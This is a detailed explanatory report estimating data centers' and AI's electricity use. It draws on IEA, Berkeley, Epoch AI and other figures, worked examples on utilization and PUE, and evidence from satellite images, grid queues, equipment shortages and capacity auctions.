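A server's rated power is the most it can draw, according to its manufacturer. Its actual draw depends on its utilization, the average share of its computing capacity in use over the year. Servers that train new AI models work almost continuously, and Smith and colleagues put their utilization at 80%. For inference, the running of finished models for users, companies need enough servers to handle the busiest hours, so many are little used at other times. Smith and colleagues assume that utilization in inference reaches only 20% by 2030.

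Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another half kilowatt-hour for cooling, power conversion and lighting. The best large sites achieve 1.1 to 1.2, according to the IEA, while older sites and those that companies run for themselves are at 1.5 to 1.7. Moving computing from a site with a PUE of 1.6 to one with a PUE of 1.2 would reduce its total electricity use by a quarter.

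US data centers had an average PUE (total electricity use divided by the electricity used for computing) of 1.45 in 2024, but Smith and colleagues estimate only 1.145 for sites that serve AI. Because PUE can't fall below 1, better cooling and power supply could cut those AI sites' electricity use by at most another 13%. A low PUE doesn't mean that the computing is efficient, because electricity used by idle servers counts as computing and so doesn't worsen the ratio.

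### A worked example with 100,000 AI chips

In a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 AI chips rated at 1,000 watts each, the chips alone can draw 100 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, divides the power of a large AI site into nested layers: the chips, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment, and the whole facility. It calculates the facility's power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5, a factor it estimated from a site with one recent type of Nvidia server. The hypothetical cluster would therefore need 250 megawatts at full load. With a PUE of 1.14, about 220 megawatts of that would go to computing equipment.

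The company uses the cluster for inference, at 20% utilization. If the equipment draws 80% of its rated power (176 megawatts) when busy and 20% (44 megawatts) when idle, the average draw is 0.2 × 176 + 0.8 × 44 = 70.4 megawatts, half of which goes to idle equipment. Over 8,760 hours that comes to 0.62 TWh, and multiplying by the PUE gives 0.70 TWh for the whole site.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

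| Assumption | Average draw of computing equipment (MW) | Site's use in a year (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 0.70 | – |
| 15% fewer chips | 60 | 0.60 | −15% |
| PUE of 1.2 | 70 | 0.74 | +5% |
| Utilization of 30% | 84 | 0.83 | +19% |
| Idle power at 30% of rated power | 88 | 0.88 | +25% |
| Idle power at 50% of rated power | 123 | 1.23 | +75% |
| Training, with a utilization of 80% | 150 | 1.49 | +113% |

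The estimate depends most on what the chips are doing. The same hardware uses more than twice as much electricity for training as for inference, and running it at full load all year would take 2.2 TWh, three times the starting case. Idle power has the second-largest effect. Differences in PUE among modern sites matter little, though a PUE of 1.6 would raise the total by 40%.

Smith and colleagues find much the same for the whole United States. Their main estimate is that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030. Cutting shipments of AI chips by 15% lowers that to 578 TWh, and shortening the chips' lifetime from five years to four lowers it to 590 TWh. Raising both the idle power and the utilization of inference servers to 30% has the largest effect, increasing the total by 20.6%, to 782 TWh. The total would be 521 TWh if every uncertain input turned out low and 843 TWh if every one turned out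 high.

The most important inputs are among the least certain. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support the estimate that idle servers draw 20% of their rated power. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that the figure could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to answer users quickly, but a hardware architect at a large chipmaker agreed with the lower figure. In their previous report, the Berkeley researchers put utilization during inference at 40%. They have since lowered it on the advice of several experts, without measurements to confirm either number.

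### The IEA's estimates and projections

The IEA also starts from server shipments, using data from Omdia. It estimates that data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17%. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* (2026), the IEA estimates that AI-focused sites used 155 TWh of the 2025 total. Their use grew 50% that year, so it must have been a little over 100 TWh in 2024.

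| Electricity use (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | about 103 | 155 | 465 |
| Other data centers | about 312 | 330 | about 485 |
| All data centers | 415 | 485 | 950 |

AI-focused sites accounted for about 52 of the 70 TWh that data centers added to their electricity use in 2025. Electricity use at all other data centers grew about 6%. In the IEA's base case, use at AI-focused sites triples by 2030 and accounts for two-thirds of the growth in data-center use over that period, a slightly smaller share than in 2025.

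The split only approximates AI's electricity use, because AI-focused sites also contain ordinary servers and some AI runs in ordinary data centers. Another measure is the electricity used by servers with AI chips, excluding cooling and other equipment. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 special report, attributes almost half of the growth in data-center electricity use between 2024 and 2030 to these servers.

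The IEA's alternatives to the base case are a Lift-Off Case with faster adoption of AI and fewer obstacles to building, a Headwinds Case with slower adoption and more obstacles, and a High Efficiency Case in which better software and hardware meet the same demand with less electricity. The data scientist Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume* that all three are within about 100 TWh of the base case in 2030.

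A year earlier the range was wider. Consumption in the Lift-Off Case tripled between 2024 and 2030, which would mean roughly 1,250 TWh in 2030. The IEA has since brought that case closer to the base case for the years before 2030 because of shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections. The cases diverge widely after 2030. In the 2025 report, data centers use about 700 TWh in 2035 in the Headwinds Case, 970 TWh in the High Efficiency Case and more than 1,700 TWh in the Lift-Off Case.

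The narrow range for 2030 probably understates the uncertainty, because it comes from varying the speed of adoption, construction and efficiency gains within a single model. The Berkeley estimates, which also vary idle power and the lifetime of chips, range from 20% below to 30% above the main figure for the same year.

### Data centers' share of growth and of the speed-up

The world used about 830 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, so the 70 TWh from data centers was about 8% of the increase. AI-focused sites alone accounted for about 6%. The projected shares to 2030 are similar. In the IEA's base case, data centers add 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030, just under 9% of the 5,400 TWh increase the agency expects in world demand. AI-focused sites add 310 TWh, a little under 6%.

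Data centers' share of the speed-up in global electricity demand growth depends on how fast their use grows in 2026, and the IEA's July forecast gives no figure for that. If their use grows 17% again, they will add 82 TWh of demand, about 12 TWh more than they added in 2025. The IEA forecasts that the world's yearly increase will rise by 197 TWh, so data centers would account for 6% of the speed-up. The table shows their share at other growth rates, using the same IEA forecast for the world.

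| Growth in data-center use in 2026 | Added in 2026 (TWh) | Change from 2025 (TWh) | Share of world growth | Share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | −22 | 5% | −11% |
| 14.4% | 70 | 0 | 7% | 0% |
| 17% | 82 | +12 | 8% | 6% |
| 20% | 97 | +27 | 9% | 14% |
| 25% | 121 | +51 | 12% | 26% |
| 29% | 141 | +71 | 14% | 36% |

If data centers' electricity use grows by 14.4% in 2026, it will rise by 70 TWh, the same amount as in 2025, and contribute nothing to the speed-up in global demand growth. The IEA's base case, in which data centers go from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, implies the same average yearly rate. It is therefore compatible with no contribution from data centers, though their growth could well be faster than average early in the period and slower later.

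There is good reason to expect data-center electricity use to grow by more than 17%. The fastest-growing sites now make up a larger share of the total, which raises the overall growth rate even if no type of data center grows faster than before. If use grows 50% again at AI-focused sites and 6% at all others, the total rises by 97 TWh, or 20%. AI-focused sites would then account for almost all of the acceleration in data-center use, adding 26 TWh more than they did in 2025. That is about 13% of the acceleration in global electricity demand.

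For data centers to cause half of the speed-up, their electricity use would have to grow about 35% in 2026, twice as fast as in 2025. Rounding also affects their estimated share. If their use rose by 65 or 75 TWh in 2025 instead of 70, a rise of 82 TWh in 2026 would account for 9% or 4% of the speed-up, respectively.

### How other estimates compare

S&P Global, a financial data company, estimates that the world's data centers used 788 TWh of electricity in 2025, over 60% more than the IEA's estimate. Our World in Data attributes most of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to process transactions, because only S&P includes it. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, which leaves 100 to 150 TWh of the gap unexplained.

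Much of the remainder is probably due to method. S&P starts from the capacity of data centers and assumes a rate of use, whereas the IEA starts from the equipment inside them. The IEA's figures imply that the world's commercial data centers, which belong to big technology companies or rent out space, have a capacity of about 80 GW. At full capacity all year, they would use about 700 TWh. S&P's total without cryptocurrency is roughly 600 TWh, so these sites would have to average more than 80% of capacity to account for all of it. Smith and colleagues suggest that US data centers use only about half the capacity of their grid connections, although that is a somewhat different measure.

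S&P may also count more sites, such as the server rooms that companies run for themselves. The IEA includes company-run data centers in its total, but not in the 80 GW figure. The IEA's estimate covers the switches and routers inside a data center, but not users' phones and computers. Telephone masts and long-distance cables are not part of a data center either.

S&P's and the IEA's estimates of data-center electricity use differ less in growth rate than in level. S&P's figure rose by an average of 14% a year from 2020 to 2025, and the IEA's by 12%. If use grew 17% in both 2025 and 2026 from S&P's higher total, data centers would account for about 14% of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025 and 10% of the speed-up, which are larger shares than the IEA's total gives but still not large.

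Estimates of recent electricity use by American data centers are close together. Smith and colleagues put it at 192 TWh in 2024, and the IEA's 2025 report implies about 185 TWh. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, says that historical estimates now broadly agree after years of wide disagreement. But Smith's team and the IEA both use Omdia's data on AI servers, so if Omdia has missed or double-counted equipment, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

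The Berkeley estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, about 50% higher than the figure of about 430 TWh in the IEA's 2025 report. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments, since they used data from late 2025. They also assume that every custom AI chip in the data goes to the United States, although Google runs some of its own in Asia and Europe. When they tested the estimate with 15% fewer AI chips, which partly allows for this, the total fell by only 11%, so most of the gap remains.

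If the IEA's estimate for other countries and Smith and colleagues' higher estimate for the United States are both right, data centers worldwide would use roughly 1,170 TWh in 2030. They would account for about 12% of the growth in world electricity demand from 2025 to 2030, instead of 9%.

The difference already affects 2026. Smith and colleagues expect US data-center use to grow 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, adding about 42 TWh in the first year and 68 TWh in the second. American data centers alone would therefore contribute 26 TWh, or 13%, of the speed-up in global demand growth. But the IEA's July forecast implies that all uses of electricity in the United States add only about 77 TWh in 2026. Both forecasts can be right only if the rest of the American economy adds less than 10 TWh. Through 2030, data-center growth on the Berkeley estimate would account for nearly all of the 420 TWh increase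 that the IEA expects for the whole country. Smith and colleagues avoid this conflict by using a much higher forecast of total demand, from the organization that oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

Gartner, a technology research firm, forecasts that data centers worldwide will use 565 TWh in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. That is nearly 17% more than the IEA's figure for 2025. Gartner expects only 204 TWh of it to be used in the United States, about a third less than Smith and colleagues estimate for the same year, so similar world totals can hide large disagreements about individual countries. Gartner expects AI servers to account for 31% of the total, up from roughly 20% in 2025, and the electricity use of conventional servers to rise by just 1.2%.

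Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on the AI part of the IEA's estimate. Epoch AI calculates that the AI chips the five largest makers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, including servers and cooling. That is 263 TWh over a full year. In the worked example, equipment draws an average of 32% of its rated power for inference and 68% for training. At those rates, the chips, servers and cooling would use 84 TWh a year if all the chips did inference and 179 TWh if they all did training.

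The IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused sites is closer to the upper end of this range, although the agency says inference now uses more energy than training. The number of chips also grew throughout the year, so average capacity in 2025 was below 30 GW. Either AI chips are busier than Smith and colleagues assume, or AI-focused sites contain a lot of other equipment. The difference could be several tens of terawatt-hours, which is more than data centers are likely to contribute to the speed-up in 2026.

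### Energy per task and total use

The energy AI needs for a given task is falling by a factor of ten or more each year, according to the IEA. If efficiency keeps improving at that pace, AI's total energy use might level off. Researchers and the IEA disagree more about how much the decline can limit total use than about the decline itself.

Part of the decline comes from better models. The amount of computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. AI chips have also improved, doing 30% to 40% more computing per watt each year. Together these explain a little under a fourfold reduction. The rest has to come from how engineers run the models, for instance by processing many requests at once, storing results for reuse or calculating with less precise numbers. Google reported that the energy for a text request to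 its Gemini model fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

Estimates from 2025 put the electricity used to answer a simple question at 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours, about what a microwave oven uses in a second. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 for the average ChatGPT query, without explaining the calculation. Researchers at Microsoft estimated a median of 0.34 for very large models, and Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 for a typical ChatGPT query.

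Other kinds of request use far more electricity. The IEA compares them using tests that the AI company Hugging Face ran on openly available models, and adds its own estimates for agents, which carry out a task in several steps. The figures cover only the electricity used by the chips.

| Request | Electricity used by the chips (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Text answer from a medium-sized model | 0.05 |
| Text answer from a large model | 0.31 |
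| Agent task using the medium-sized model | 1.14 |
| Text answer from the medium-sized model, with reasoning | 7.6 |
| Agent task using the medium-sized model, with reasoning | 50 |

Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers, raises the energy for a text answer about 150-fold in the same model. The agent figures assume four to six successive calls to the model, and the IEA presents them as order-of-magnitude estimates because real agents vary widely. They do not apply directly to commercial services, which engineers tune more carefully than a standard test allows. Ritchie estimates that including cooling and other equipment could nearly double them. Generating video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

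A median, such as Google's, can be low even when heavy requests use most of the electricity. Suppose that 99 requests out of 100 take 0.3 watt-hours each and the other takes 100. The median is 0.3 watt-hours, but the average is about 1.3, and the heavy request accounts for more than three-quarters of the energy.

In Ritchie's example of a heavy user, someone who starts 24 agent tasks a day, at 100 watt-hours each, uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, about 7% of an average American's share of the country's electricity use. If 100 million people did the same every day, they would use 88 TWh a year, more than the increase in electricity use by all data centers in 2025. That assumes no further gains in efficiency. At the recent pace of improvement, the same tasks would take a tenth as much electricity a year later.

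Growth in usage has so far outweighed the efficiency savings. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025. If every task had become ten times more efficient, the amount of work, measured in equivalent tasks, would have had to grow 15-fold. The large AI companies reported about three times as many active users as a year earlier, so each user would have accounted for roughly five times as much work. This is only an illustration, because AI-focused sites also train models and serve businesses, and not every task improved by the same factor, but it is consistent with a shift toward longer and more complex requests.

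Lower costs encourage more use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Mytton gives more weight to companies' incentive to save money on electricity, and therefore doubts the highest forecasts. The IEA's High Efficiency Case supports a middle position. In that case, data centers use more than 15% less electricity in 2035 than in the base case, but still about twice as much as in 2025.

Based on the bottom-up equations, using less computing per task will probably have little effect on total electricity use in 2026. The equations include how many servers companies own, how much power the servers draw and how busy they are, but not the number of requests. If a model answers a question with a tenth of the computing, total electricity use falls only if the company buys fewer chips or leaves its existing ones idle more often. Companies short of chips are more likely to use the freed capacity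 for other work. They could reduce their orders later if demand for AI is lower than expected, but that would affect electricity use mainly after 2026.

Nobody outside the companies knows what most of the capacity is for. The IEA calculates that 10 billion text requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. Ritchie points out that this is only about 2% of the electricity AI-focused sites used in 2025. The published figures for training don't account for the rest either. Training Grok 4, a large model from xAI, took an estimated 0.31 TWh.

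Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation for the gap is AI that people use without asking for it, in search results, social media feeds, advertising and translation, along with growing use by businesses. Heavy agent tasks alone are unlikely to explain it for 2025, because at 100 watt-hours each, it would have taken more than 4 billion of them a day to use 155 TWh. Idle servers use half of the electricity for computing in the worked example, so they could explain part of the gap if per-request estimates leave them out. The companies that have published per-request figures have not said how they divide their capacity between training, chatbots, video, agents and other services.

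## Direct observation of data-center sites, grid requests and regional load

### Satellite tracking of AI sites

Satellite images provide a partial check on models of data-center electricity use because they show construction directly. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists describes them as useful independent verification because public information about these sites is often incomplete.

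For its April 2026 report, the IEA tracked 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, each designed to draw between 600 MW and 5 GW. It estimated their capacity from the floor space completed and found that it had tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW. By November the IEA was tracking 93 AI sites, whose capacity had grown tenfold in two years, according to a Chinese news report on the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026).

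Capacity that triples in 18 months doubles about every 11 months, and capacity that grows tenfold in two years doubles about every seven. Both rates are much higher than the 50% growth in electricity use at AI-focused sites in 2025. Much of the difference probably arises because the IEA picked very large new projects, many of which would have been bare ground two years earlier. For example, if the world's older AI sites had 20 GW of capacity and stayed the same while a group of new ones grew tenfold in two years, from 0.5 to 5 GW, total capacity would rise by only 22%, from 20.5 to 25 GW.

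The increase in gigawatts is therefore more informative than the growth rate. Finished capacity at the 21 American sites grew by about 4 GW in 18 months. If the sites eventually draw 70% of their capacity on average, the new capacity will use about 25 TWh a year, so each year of construction adds about 16 TWh to annual demand. In the IEA's model, AI-focused sites worldwide added 52 TWh of demand in 2025. The images are compatible with that estimate, but the sites they show account for less than a third of it. Epoch AI's data on chip sales also suggest that most AI computing happens elsewhere, since the 21 sites had room for only about a fifth of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

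These sites could contribute more in 2026, because their designs total at least 17 GW and leave room for much more growth. If their capacity tripled again in the next 18 months, it would rise by another 12 GW. At the same average draw, their annual electricity use would grow by 49 TWh per year, 33 TWh more than the yearly increase over the previous 18 months. That difference equals about a sixth of the forecast speed-up in world electricity demand growth. The sites' demand would probably grow more slowly than this, because operators fill a finished building with servers in stages.

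### What images can and cannot reveal

Satellite images show cleared land, roofs, cooling units, generators and substations. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, Epoch AI's researchers find candidate sites in company announcements, permits and utilities' connection queues, then use satellite images to confirm that construction is under way. They estimate capacity from the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment, the substation and any chip counts the company has disclosed. The website's charts mark the dates when someone examined a site, because the lines between those dates are inferred.

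Floor space alone is an uncertain guide to a data center's power capacity. A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, drew about 13 kilowatts with the chips Nvidia introduced in 2020 and draws 130 kilowatts with its current chips. Nvidia has also announced racks that will draw 600 kilowatts. Two buildings of the same size can therefore differ more than tenfold in power. Cooling equipment is a better guide because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, but engineers size that equipment for the hottest days and maximum use.

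An ordinary photograph can't show how much electricity a site is drawing. The building may be half empty, or full of servers waiting for work. Training and inference also look identical from above, despite their very different power use. Even a power reading taken at the moment of the photograph would be a poor guide to the year's average, because power use can change very quickly. The IEA cites one block of an AI training site whose draw rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second.

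### Announced projects in terawatt-hours

金融界 reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about the United Kingdom's peak demand. These are probably the sites that the IEA follows by satellite. The IET, a British engineering institution, also gives a figure of 50 GW in *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, but for 140 data centers that developers have proposed in the United Kingdom alone. That is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

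The electricity that 50 GW of projects would use in a year depends on their load factor, the average power a site draws divided by the maximum it can draw. The table shows annual use at several load factors. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organization, measured two of these load factors, and the IEA reports them.

| Load factor | Basis | Use in a year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full load in every hour | 438 |
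| 75% | Average of the very large sites that the institute examined | 329 |
| 70% | IEA's assumption in its analysis of onsite power plants | 307 |
| 57% | Average of smaller sites that rent out space | 250 |
| 50% | Smith and colleagues' suggestion for US sites | 219 |

The IEA also gives a range of 75% to 90% for data centers' load factors, but it defines the term differently, as average use divided by actual peak use. A site with a 1 GW connection that peaks at 600 MW could have a load factor of 90% but average only 54% of its connection. Applying the higher range to announced capacity would therefore overstate electricity use.

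At a load factor of 70%, the projects would use 307 TWh a year, close to the 310 TWh by which the IEA expects annual electricity use at AI-focused sites to grow from 2025 to 2030. Some of the capacity is already running, and the rest will open over several years. If all 50 GW opened evenly over five years, annual demand would rise by about 61 TWh each year, compared with the 52 TWh that all AI-focused sites added in 2025. The announced projects are large enough to support strong growth through 2030, but they do not by themselves imply a big jump in 2026.

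### Grid connection queues

Power plants, storage projects and large electricity users all need the grid operator's permission to connect. The operator first studies whether the network can take the project safely and which lines or substations would need upgrades. In February 2026, the IEA counted more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in connection queues worldwide. It estimated that up to 1,600 GW could connect in the near term if operators used existing lines more fully and offered connections on the condition that they could restrict a customer's use at busy times.

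The 2,500 GW includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries, so it does not measure future demand. If it were all data centers with a 70% load factor, they would use about 15,300 TWh a year, more than half of the world's current electricity consumption.

Large users' requests to connect to the Texas grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) totaled about 63 GW in December 2024, and data centers made up three-quarters of that. The total reached 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. Texas's record peak demand is 85 GW. Data centers account for 160 GW of the requests, twice the capacity of all commercial data centers now operating worldwide.

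Developers have good reasons to request far more grid capacity than they will use. A company that wants one 500-megawatt site may apply in four places and build wherever it gets a connection first, which puts 2,000 megawatts in the queues. Longer queues encourage more of these duplicate applications, which lengthen the queues further. Other developers apply before they have a tenant or financing. Even companies that build tend to reserve too much capacity, because they install computers in stages and may not be able to get a larger connection later.

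The IEA concludes that only a limited and uncertain share of the pipeline may be built, without estimating that share. Several cases suggest that it could be small in the near term:

- In the Canadian province of Alberta, data centers requested 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. The grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW, or 7.5% of the requests.
- In China, companies canceled a large number of projects after senior officials, including the president, warned against building too many.
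- In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. At the $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt that the most advanced AI sites cost, that would be 2 to 2.5 GW, or more if the announced sums leave out the computers.

These cases show that counting grid requests is a poor way to forecast demand for the next year or two. They cannot be used to calculate a global completion rate, because a delayed project may still open later, and a developer who gives up in Alberta may build in Texas.

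Electricity traders don't seem to expect everything in the Texas queue to be built either. In March 2026, contracts for power delivered in northern Texas cost about the same for each year through 2030, apart from seasonal swings. If traders expected even half of the 230 GW to arrive by then without matching new supply, prices for the later years should have been much higher. The IEA attributes the flat prices partly to doubts about the queue and partly to the solar, wind and battery projects that will add supply. Few people trade contracts that far ahead, so the prices are weak evidence.

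Regulators have begun to make speculative requests more expensive. In 24 US states, they or the utilities have proposed or approved rules such as deposits that a developer loses if it does not build, minimum monthly payments for up to 20 years, and fees for closing early. Some grid operators also now give priority to applicants that are ready to build, rather than serving everyone strictly in order of arrival. If these rules work, queues could shrink sharply even if companies still intend to build just as many data centers.

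### Waits for equipment, chips and connections

A developer can build a data center in one to two years, but much of what it needs takes longer to get. The waits below come from the IEA's April report.

| Item | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| New memory-chip factory | About 2 years |

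The expansion of AI hardware has strained electricity grids and disrupted equipment supply, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (reported in Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Because companies have to wait for grid connections and equipment, decisions they made years earlier largely determine how much electricity data centers use in 2026 and 2027. A site that opens in 2026 usually got its grid connection and ordered its transformers well before that year. A project announced in late 2026 can hardly affect consumption before 2028 unless the company already has a connection and the equipment.

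Chips are scarce as well. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and the amount in a leading system will have grown from under 150 gigabytes in 2023 to more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. The war in the Middle East adds another risk because Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and cannot easily replace.

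Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, which limits how much AI could contribute to the speed-up in electricity demand. At the average draws in the earlier worked example (32% of rated power for inference and 68% for training), 25 GW of servers would use between 80 and 170 TWh a year, including about 14% extra for cooling and other equipment. If other data centers again added 18 TWh, as in 2025, total data-center demand would grow by roughly 100 to 190 TWh, compared with 70 TWh in 2025. This extra growth of 30 to 120 TWh equals 15% to 60% of the global speed-up the IEA forecasts for 2026.

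The upper figure is very unlikely. To reach it, companies would have to install all 25 GW at the start of the year, use every server for training and retire none of their old ones. But the calculation is useful because it relies on factory output instead of forecasts of AI use. Even under extreme assumptions, AI data centers could not account for the whole acceleration.

Company budgets suggest a lower maximum. The largest technology companies and a few specialized AI cloud providers plan capital spending of $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. If all of it went into advanced AI sites at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, it would pay for 14 to 18 GW, which is 6 to 8 GW more than the 2025 budget would have bought. At a 70% load factor, that extra capacity would use about 37 to 47 TWh a year, or roughly a fifth of the speed-up in global demand growth. The effect in 2026 is probably smaller,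 because much of the money pays for sites that will open later and higher memory prices mean each dollar buys less computing.

These shortages have slowed growth but have not stopped it. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, although transformers, turbines and grid connections were already scarce. In a June 2026 presentation, the IEA said that bottlenecks in energy and technology supply had kept its central outlook to 2030 close to the one it published a year earlier, despite the boom in investment. Its 2030 figure has since risen only slightly, to roughly 1,000 TWh in one scenario of the November *World Energy Outlook*, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

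### Onsite gas plants

Some developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, nearly always with natural gas. The largest data center to have relied mainly on its own power plant, in Tennessee, ran on more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025. It cut back on the turbines when it got a 150-megawatt grid connection and 150 megawatts of batteries.

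Most onsite projects are still plans. In its April report, the IEA counted 5.6 GW of onsite gas plants under construction, more than 70 GW in development and another 21 GW at the proposal stage, almost all in the United States. The IEA later counted 47 GW of projects there, so even their total capacity is uncertain. The agency also used satellite images to track 63 of the plants, with a combined capacity of 50 GW.

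| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No construction yet | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

Builders broke ground on about 7 GW of power plant capacity in a year, while the share of finished capacity did not change. At that pace, starting work on the rest would take another five years. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to be powering data centers by 2030, at most about a quarter of the roughly 100 GW pipeline. These figures are the clearest evidence available of how construction compares with announced projects, although power plants may advance more slowly than the data centers they are supposed to serve.

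One obstacle is that an onsite plant needs spare turbines. Suppose a data center needs 1 GW at all times and uses 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. With ten turbines, all ten are working at once only 60% of the time (0.95^10). With 13, at least ten are working 99.7% of the time, which leaves the site short of power for about 27 hours a year. A fourteenth reduces that to just under four hours. These figures assume that the turbines fail independently, but a break in the gas pipeline would stop them all.

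The IEA calculates that data centers running on their own gas turbines need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines for each gigawatt of demand. The spare turbines make the electricity more expensive. The IEA puts the cost at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour when turbines are available only 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. The data centers also need batteries, because gas turbines cannot follow the sudden swings in AI computing.

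Onsite plants therefore move the bottleneck from the grid to the turbine factories. American buyers ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025, a little over 40% of the world total, while the leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year in total. The IEA could trace about 10% of the American orders directly to data centers. Utilities in states with many data centers placed some of the other orders partly to meet data-center demand, but orders also rose sharply in states with few data centers. The IEA says data centers did not directly cause the increase in orders outside the United States.

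A data center's servers use the same amount of electricity whether it is generated onsite or drawn from the grid, so onsite generation does not reduce global demand. But a site that runs entirely on its own turbines appears in neither the grid operator's daily load figures nor a utility's sales, and statisticians have to get its consumption from the company. If many such sites open, grid records will understate the growth in data-center electricity use.

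### How a small global share can dominate a local grid

Data centers used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. In the United States, they used about 5.5%, based on Smith and colleagues' estimate of their consumption. Their share reaches 20% to 30% in the states, cities and regions where they cluster, according to the IEA. About 60% of the world's data-center capacity is in clusters, which the agency defines as groups of sites within a 100-kilometer radius that total at least 500 megawatts. Companies build near one another to share fast data links, skilled workers and tax incentives.

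Data centers account for a larger share of growth than of consumption wherever other uses are growing slowly. In a hypothetical region that uses 100 TWh a year, 25 TWh of it in data centers, 20% growth in data centers would add 5 TWh, and 1% growth in everything else would add 0.75 TWh. Regional demand would rise 5.75%, with data centers causing 87% of the increase. The same 5 TWh would be only about half a percent of the 1,030 TWh increase in global demand that the IEA expects in 2026.

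The US figures lie between these extremes. The IEA attributes about half of US demand growth to data centers, both in 2025 and over the years to 2030. Half of the 2025 increase is about 43 TWh, close to the Berkeley model's 42 TWh. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures come from models of servers rather than measurements.

Other causes of growth can hide or exaggerate the effect of data centers in regional load records. In the United States, a hot summer added to demand in 2024 and a cold winter in 2025, and analysts would have to remove those effects before attributing the rest to data centers. Demand on mild nights is a useful clue because few people run heaters or air conditioners then, while most data centers keep working. But a new factory that runs around the clock would also raise demand on those nights.

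Large AI sites also tend to be near cities, although a company could in principle train a model almost anywhere. Of the 21 American sites the IEA followed by satellite, 19 are within 65 kilometers of a city with at least 100,000 people. Many of them will eventually use far more power than the nearby city.

Few countries outside the United States have seen a similar effect at national level. In its discussion of the worldwide rise in turbine orders, the IEA names Ireland and Malaysia as exceptions, where data centers have been a major cause of growth in electricity demand. Both have small power systems. A single 1 GW site with a load factor of 70% uses about 6 TWh a year, which would be a fifth of all consumption in a country that uses 30 TWh but less than 0.1% in China. The site adds the same amount to world demand in either place, so a large share of one country's demand is weak evidence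 of AI's share of global growth.

### Capacity prices in the eastern United States

The best-documented case of local strain is in the region served by PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in Virginia and other parts of the eastern United States. Northern Virginia has the world's most important cluster of data centers. PJM holds auctions to pay power plant owners for having generating capacity available in a future year. It uses its forecast of that year's peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. If the forecast rises faster than companies can build plants, the price of capacity rises, and consumers across the region share the cost.

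PJM's last two auctions before April 2026 reached the maximum price the rules allow. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, named the large data-center loads in the forecasts as a key cause. The IEA also cites years-long waits to connect new power plants and PJM's decision to credit some gas plants with less capacity because they were less dependable under its new method of calculation. The monitor also criticized the auction's design for making prices too sensitive to the assumptions in PJM's models.

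The auction price depends on expected demand, so it can reach the maximum before the data centers have used any electricity. PJM's forecasts may include the same project more than once if a developer has applied at several locations. PJM has lowered the forecast of 2026 demand that it made a year earlier, but raised its forecasts for later years. Consumers can therefore pay more because of data centers that open late or never open. The record prices are not evidence that electricity use in the region has already risen as fast as PJM expected.

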